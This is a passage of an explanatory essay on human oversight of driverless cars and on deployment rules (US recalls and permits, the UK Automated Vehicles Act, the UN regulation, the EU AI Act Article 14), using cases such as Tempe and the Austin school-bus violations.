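The controller did not know what the onboard systems had advised because the equipment did not send him that information. Either the controller's plan or the onboard systems' plan might have worked if both crews had followed it. German investigators found that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Russian crew had kept descending despite the onboard system's instruction to climb. They also criticised the rules for being inconsistent about what pilots should do when the controller's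 instructions conflicted with the onboard system's. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the onboard system.

The rule works because the onboard system has more up-to-date information about the two aircraft than a controller does, and there is no time to discuss it. In other situations, a person should be able to overrule the machine. The Cruise car had lost track of the woman it hit, so someone with a view of the scene should have had that power. Both cases needed a decision in advance about who has the final say in each kind of situation.

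### Critics of oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, and that the policies can make things worse by letting agencies justify flawed systems on the grounds that a person will check them. Green proposes that agencies first show that using an algorithm is appropriate, then provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit the plan to democratic review.

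In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish defines a *moral crumple zone* as a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. She compares a human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers, since blaming the operator protects the system and the company behind it.

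The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits her description. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator deserved some blame because she was looking at a phone when her job was to watch the road. But Uber had given one person a task that people are known to do badly, and had delayed the car's warning until it was useless.

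Remote assistants could end up in a similar position. Waymo told the senator that agents who make mistakes immediately lose their certification and must retrain before they can return. This may improve their work, but retraining the agent who answered "No" in Austin would not change how much weight the car gives to a single answer.

### When oversight works

Green's criticism applies best to people who must approve many decisions quickly, with little information beyond what the software provides. People with more time and a different view of the situation can do much better. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The system had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.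 Petrov had several minutes, knew something about war that the system did not take into account, and had the authority to report his own assessment. His case shows that a person can catch a system's error, but not how often officers would do so.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change what the system does, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. These requirements explain why putting a person "in the loop" can achieve little. The Tempe operator could brake but wasn't watching, and the Zurich controller could give orders but lacked a crucial fact.

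Stopping the car where it is safe can give a person time, but the person also needs information that the software lacks or has misunderstood. Zoox told the senator that its remote staff can see and hear what the car sees and hears, and can see its planned next move. This helps them understand the car's plan, but if a van hides a child from the car's sensors, the staff can't see the child either.

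Authority is more complicated, because the best rule depends on how much harm waiting does. If a car could proceed only when the software and the agent both judged it safe, the Waymo in Austin might well have stayed behind the school bus's stop arm. The same rule would have stopped even more cars in San Francisco if it had applied at every dark traffic light. Requiring agreement makes sense where proceeding wrongly could kill a child and waiting takes half a minute, but not where hundreds of waiting cars could block ambulances.

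People also need to keep practising. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automating the easy parts of a job leaves people with the hard ones and less practice at them. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans so that screeners see threats more often and managers can measure how many they miss. Driverless-car companies could similarly send agents recorded scenes of school buses among their live requests and publish the error rate. Motional's reply to the senator suggests that the work also keeps changing, which is another reason to test regularly. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote assistance in 2022 but only about 6% in 2026.

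Companies differ in how they manage workload. May Mobility gives its remote staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time, which could encourage hasty answers when a queue builds up. Average response time is a poor measure of these effects, so companies should also report the slowest responses during a surge, how often agents correct the software, and how often their input causes it to abandon a right decision. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said that the San Francisco blackout showed a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)).

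Some judgement calls are much easier to make before the trip. A traffic engineer and a head teacher could visit the school at three o'clock and watch where children step out between the vans. They could look at the street from both the pavement and the road, spend an afternoon working through any disagreements and agreeing on a speed, and return a month later to see how the cars were driving.

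## Rules and criteria for permitting deployment

A traffic engineer and a head teacher may agree on a speed for the street outside a school, but driverless-car companies have to keep to it only if someone with legal authority makes it a condition of service. American federal regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong. California and the European Union examine a system before it carries paying passengers, and Britain plans to do the same. These examinations could cover judgement calls, but some parts measure only routine driving.

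### Recalls and permits in the United States

American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal standard yet covers how driving software behaves. Once the cars are on the road, NHTSA can investigate them and order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk.

This power can extend to a car's judgement. Waymo's flood recall concerned a car that slowed down when it should have stopped, and NHTSA's Santa Monica investigation is about how cautiously a car should drive on a school street. But investigators usually need an incident before they can start, and a company can often keep its cars running while it rewrites the software. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told Blad that federal law sets standards for vehicles, not drivers, so state legislatures have to deal with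 computerised drivers.

California has gone further than most states. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new permit rules in April. According to Automotive Fleet, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. It must drive 50,000 miles at each stage with cars, or 500,000 with heavy vehicles, and prepare a written argument that its system is safe.

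The mileage requirement can screen out only very unsafe systems. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would have an 83% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. A fleet three times as dangerous would still have a 57% chance. If a judgement call came up once every 10,000 miles, the cars would face about five over that distance.

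Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a company a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond, and the DMV can also demand information about risky driving, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notices carry no fine, but Koopman said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a few hundred dollars means little to a big company and that what happens next matters more. The notices also create a record of bad decisions that didn't end in a crash, and the DMV can act on such a record by restricting a permit, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways in November.

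The US Department of Transportation is renewing a reduced version of its crash-reporting requirement. Consumer Reports (2026) asked NHTSA to also require companies to report miles driven and any use of remote assistance. With the mileage, outsiders could calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo.

### The careful and competent driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally in stated locations and circumstances. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A car could therefore meet this test on a dual carriageway but not on a school street. The part of the Act that creates this scheme had not come into force as of June 2026.

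The transport secretary must also publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must be designed to make cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall. The "careful and competent" standard is higher than that of the average driver.

The UK government published ten draft principles in June in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed in September, and the government plans to put a final version to Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

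The government decided against a numerical target, such as having a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Trials in Britain will be too small to show whether a company has met one, and the minister will have to decide before collision figures are available. The draft instead describes how cars should behave. They should predict hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions, and be considerate around children and others at greater risk.

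Judgement is better tested by how a car drives than by whether it collides with anything, because an examiner can mark a car down for passing a school too fast even when no child runs out. The agency that runs British driving tests has already adapted its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. For one type of system, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

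The principles still leave the hardest decisions to whoever applies them. None specifies a safe speed for a school street or what to do when two principles conflict. For example, a car stopped at a red light may have to break a traffic law to let an ambulance behind it pass.

The same standard appears in the first global rules on automated driving, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it, and a technical template for other countries, including the United States and China. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the Regulation on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*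 (2026) explains that the countries covered by the template should begin their own process for adopting it, but may decline if they give a reason.

Both texts require a manufacturer to argue, with evidence, that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. The authority reviews the argument, checks that the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and may run its own tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on these reviews and on monitoring after launch than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

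GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* contains proposed guidance that has each manufacturer explain how it applies "competent and careful", without ranking one approach above another. This flexibility leaves room for judgement calls but also lets a company avoid them. A company could compare its software with an imaginary driver who differs only in reaction time, as Waymo did for the Santa Monica collision, and so leave the choice of speed out of the comparison. Consumer Reports is right that the standard needs objective criteria before a regulator can enforce it.

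The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They work by *type approval*, in which an authority examines a design before the manufacturer may sell it. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN Regulation to this system soon (*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Type approval covers the vehicle and its software, so a city that wanted to keep driverless taxis away from schools at the start of the school day would need a separate legal power.

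### Germany's rule on personal characteristics

Germany's 2021 statute requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that gives the highest priority to human life. If harm to someone is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by personal characteristics (Library of Congress, 2021), which makes the ethics commission's rule binding.

The German statute leaves open most of the choices a planner makes. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* notes that the statute doesn't explicitly forbid quantitative assessments, so a car might be allowed to swerve towards one person instead of three. The statute also doesn't specify how much room a car should leave a cyclist when a lorry is coming. Kirchmair's *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023) calls the statute's treatment of dilemmas "(non-)regulation".

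The statute is clearer about conflicts between rules. If a car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition. A person called the technical supervisor can then approve another manoeuvre. This leaves the decision to someone who can be held accountable for it, which works well for a single car stuck behind a van. If hundreds of cars stopped at once, their supervisors could face a backlog like the one Waymo's staff faced during the San Francisco blackout.

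### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, overrule it and stop it safely. The article doesn't require anyone to approve individual decisions, except for some biometric identification systems, where two people must confirm a match. It also doesn't specify which decisions people should make themselves.

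An amending law postponed these duties in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as hiring and the triage of emergency patients, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to cars, which remain under type-approval law. The European Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. As adopted in 2024, the Act directly covers medical software as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it under device law, which should include most software that reads mammograms. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the same indirect arrangement as cars. The Act does not cover systems that only armed forces use.

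A hospital could satisfy Article 14 by giving a radiologist the power to overrule the software and training her in its limits. She might still miss its mistakes, as the experiments with wrong suggestions showed.

### What a safety case contains

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, for example that a self-driving car can drive past schools at drop-off time as safely as a careful and competent driver. The company divides this into smaller claims and provides evidence for each. An independent reviewer then looks for gaps, such as a claim supported only by tests in dry weather.

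A safety case can cover judgement calls if its claims are specific enough. The table gives an invented example for the school street.

| Claim | Evidence | When service near schools stops |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a school run | Recordings from many schools, some without signs | It misses more than an agreed share of new recordings |
| It can stop for a child it cannot yet see | Simulations, and track tests with a dummy stepping out from behind a van | Trip records show it above the agreed speed |
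| It stays stopped for a loading school bus | Track tests with real buses and cars overtaking from behind | It passes a bus illegally after a repair |
| Remote staff answer its questions correctly | Recorded test scenes mixed in with live requests | Staff give more than an agreed share of wrong answers |

The second claim requires someone to decide how close to the car a hidden child might step out. A car that takes 0.3 seconds to start braking and then slows at 8 metres per second squared can stop within five metres from 15 mph, but to stop within three it can be going no faster than 11 mph. A company that tests only at five metres has accepted that its car may hit a child who steps out closer. This may be reasonable, since no moving car can allow for every distance, but a reviewer can see the choice and object to it.

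The number of scenes matters too. If a car handles 300 varied scenes without a mistake, its true failure rate on scenes like these is probably below 1%. The regulator should keep some of the scenes secret, or engineers may tune the software to them. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of scene in the test. A list of foreseeable conditions could easily have left out the rolling police block in San Francisco. The case for deployment therefore also needs limits on where the car may go and rules for what happens after a surprise.

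Safety cases have failed before. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though the Nimrod fleet had a safety case. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for about 30 years. A driverless-car company whose cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles could make the same assumption. Consumer Reports warns that without independent review, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides what is safe enough.

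### The request from Austin's schools

After Waymo's repair failed to end the violations around school buses, the Austin school district again asked the company to stop operating during the mornings and afternoons, while pupils were using the buses. Waymo refused, and the district could not order it to stop. Blad reports that schools in Atlanta made a similar request and told their bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a stop.

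The district had good reasons for its request. Its cameras had repeatedly recorded the failure, the announced remedy had not worked, and the people at risk were children who had no say in the matter. The request was also narrow, covering four hours on each of 180 school days, or about 8% of the hours in a year.

Suspending service would also put some passengers into human-driven cars. Suppose a city's fleet drives 10 million miles a year, including a million during the school run, half of them without passengers. At Waymo's overall rate, the fleet would have about 0.7 injury crashes over that million miles. If passengers drove themselves the half-million miles they would have ridden, Waymo's human benchmark implies about 1.9. The suspension would lead to roughly 1.2 more injury crashes a year.

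To make up for the injuries it causes, the suspension would have to prevent as many at bus stops. At Waymo's rate of perhaps 45 illegal passes a school year, about one pass in 37 would have to injure someone. If human drivers' 42 million illegal passes a year nationally were that dangerous, they would injure more than a million people a year. On a simple count of injuries, the suspension probably does more harm than good.

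The comparison is less reliable than it looks because it applies Waymo's record across five areas to one city. In IIHS's small Austin sample, Waymo's crash rate was no lower than human drivers'. A count of injuries also gives a bruised adult in a taxi the same weight as a badly hurt child, and many people would reasonably give the child more.

A narrower limit could protect the children with much smaller drawbacks. Waymo could use the district's timetable to keep its cars off streets with school-bus stops for the few minutes when a bus is due. It could lift the restriction once the cars had passed new tests with real buses, and restore it automatically after another violation. If Waymo had agreed to this before launch, nobody would have had to argue about it after children had been put in danger.

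British law would give a minister the power to impose such a limit. An authorisation must name the circumstances in which a car may drive itself, so it could exclude certain streets at certain times. The minister can suspend or change the authorisation after a single traffic infraction, or temporarily while investigating a suspected one. In Texas the decision stayed with the company. Consumer Reports found in 2024 that 52% of American adults wanted local government to keep the power to decide whether and how driverless cars may use local roads, while 21% did not.

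### Better than human drivers overall

These rules reflect a disagreement about how safe a system has to be. One view is that a driverless car should be allowed as soon as it causes less harm overall than the average human driver. The best argument for this is the number of people who will otherwise be hurt. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving at half the current death rate, they would save about 2,000 lives a year, though nobody has yet shown they can do this.

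At Waymo's mid-2026 pace of about 4 million miles a week, the same halving would save only about one life a year. A year of extra testing while fleets are small would therefore lead to few additional deaths, unless it also delayed every later stage of growth. In that case, people would eventually lose a year of the benefit at full scale, which could mean 2,000 deaths. A ban on all driverless cars could easily cause such a delay, but keeping them away from bus stops in Austin almost certainly would not.

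The prospect of a better system is a poor reason to delay deployment if engineers can improve the cars while they are in service. Suppose a fleet could save 50 lives a year starting now, or 90 a year if it started in three years. If the early fleet never improved, the later one would catch up in total lives saved almost seven years from now. But if the early fleet had received the same improvements by the time the later one started, the later one would never make up the 150 lives lost during the wait.

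This criterion allows a company to offset one kind of harm against another. A fleet that prevents hundreds of crashes at junctions could keep passing stopped school buses, because its average harm would stay low. The criterion may also lack public support. In the Consumer Reports survey, 68% of adults wanted stricter safety standards for driverless cars than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted less strict ones. A company would lose whatever time it had saved by meeting the average if a state suspended its permits after a badly handled crash, as happened with Cruise.

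### No worse in any class of situation

A stricter criterion requires a system to perform at least as well as people in every class of situation, such as school streets, floods and emergency scenes. It protects people who would otherwise face new risks in exchange for making others safer, and it gives a company a reason to fix a weakness that barely affects the system's average performance. The draft British principles include a milder version, under which cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

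The cost can be very high, as some invented figures for a country's yearly road deaths show.

| Situation | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 93 | 13 |
| School streets | 6 | 3 |
| Emergency scenes | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |

If applied strictly, the rule would keep these cars off the road until they handled emergency scenes as well as people do. A year's delay would result in 80 deaths in order to prevent three a year. If a weakness is limited to a particular place or time, a regulator can avoid the delay by excluding only that place or time. But emergency scenes can appear on any street, so nobody can exclude them in advance.

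The result also depends on how finely the situations are divided. If a regulator tests 20 classes of situation separately, and a fleet as good as human drivers has a 5% chance of failing each test, that fleet has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

Injuries in a single class are usually too rare to measure reliably. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Suppose that is 5,000, and that human drivers injure someone once in a million such meetings. Waymo would need three million meetings without an injury to show that its cars were no worse than human drivers, which would take more than 11 years. Illegal passes are much more common. If human drivers passed illegally once in 200 meetings, 600 meetings without a violation would be enough, which would take about a day. The criterion is practical if regulators count bad decisions as well as injuries.

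### No machine decisions on conflicts of value

Some people would let software handle routine decisions but have a person decide every conflict of values, however well the software performed. They argue that anyone who loses out in such a conflict is owed a reason from a person who can be questioned and, if necessary, removed from the job. Software can't take that responsibility, even if it produces a plausible explanation. The argument is strongest when the choice is grave and there is time to make it, as with the use of nuclear weapons.

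Nobody can follow this criterion literally on the road. Every speed a car chooses when passing a row of parked vans trades delay against danger, and a car that referred each of these choices to a person would hardly move. Requiring a person to decide every conflict would in practice rule out driverless cars and lose whatever lives they would save.

A workable deployment rule would require people to settle moral conflicts in advance, as they do with the rules for allocating kidneys. Before a self-driving car could drive past schools, a named official would have to approve its speed there and publish the reasons. Software would then apply that decision thousands of times a day, and a parent who thought the speed was too high would know whom to ask to change it.
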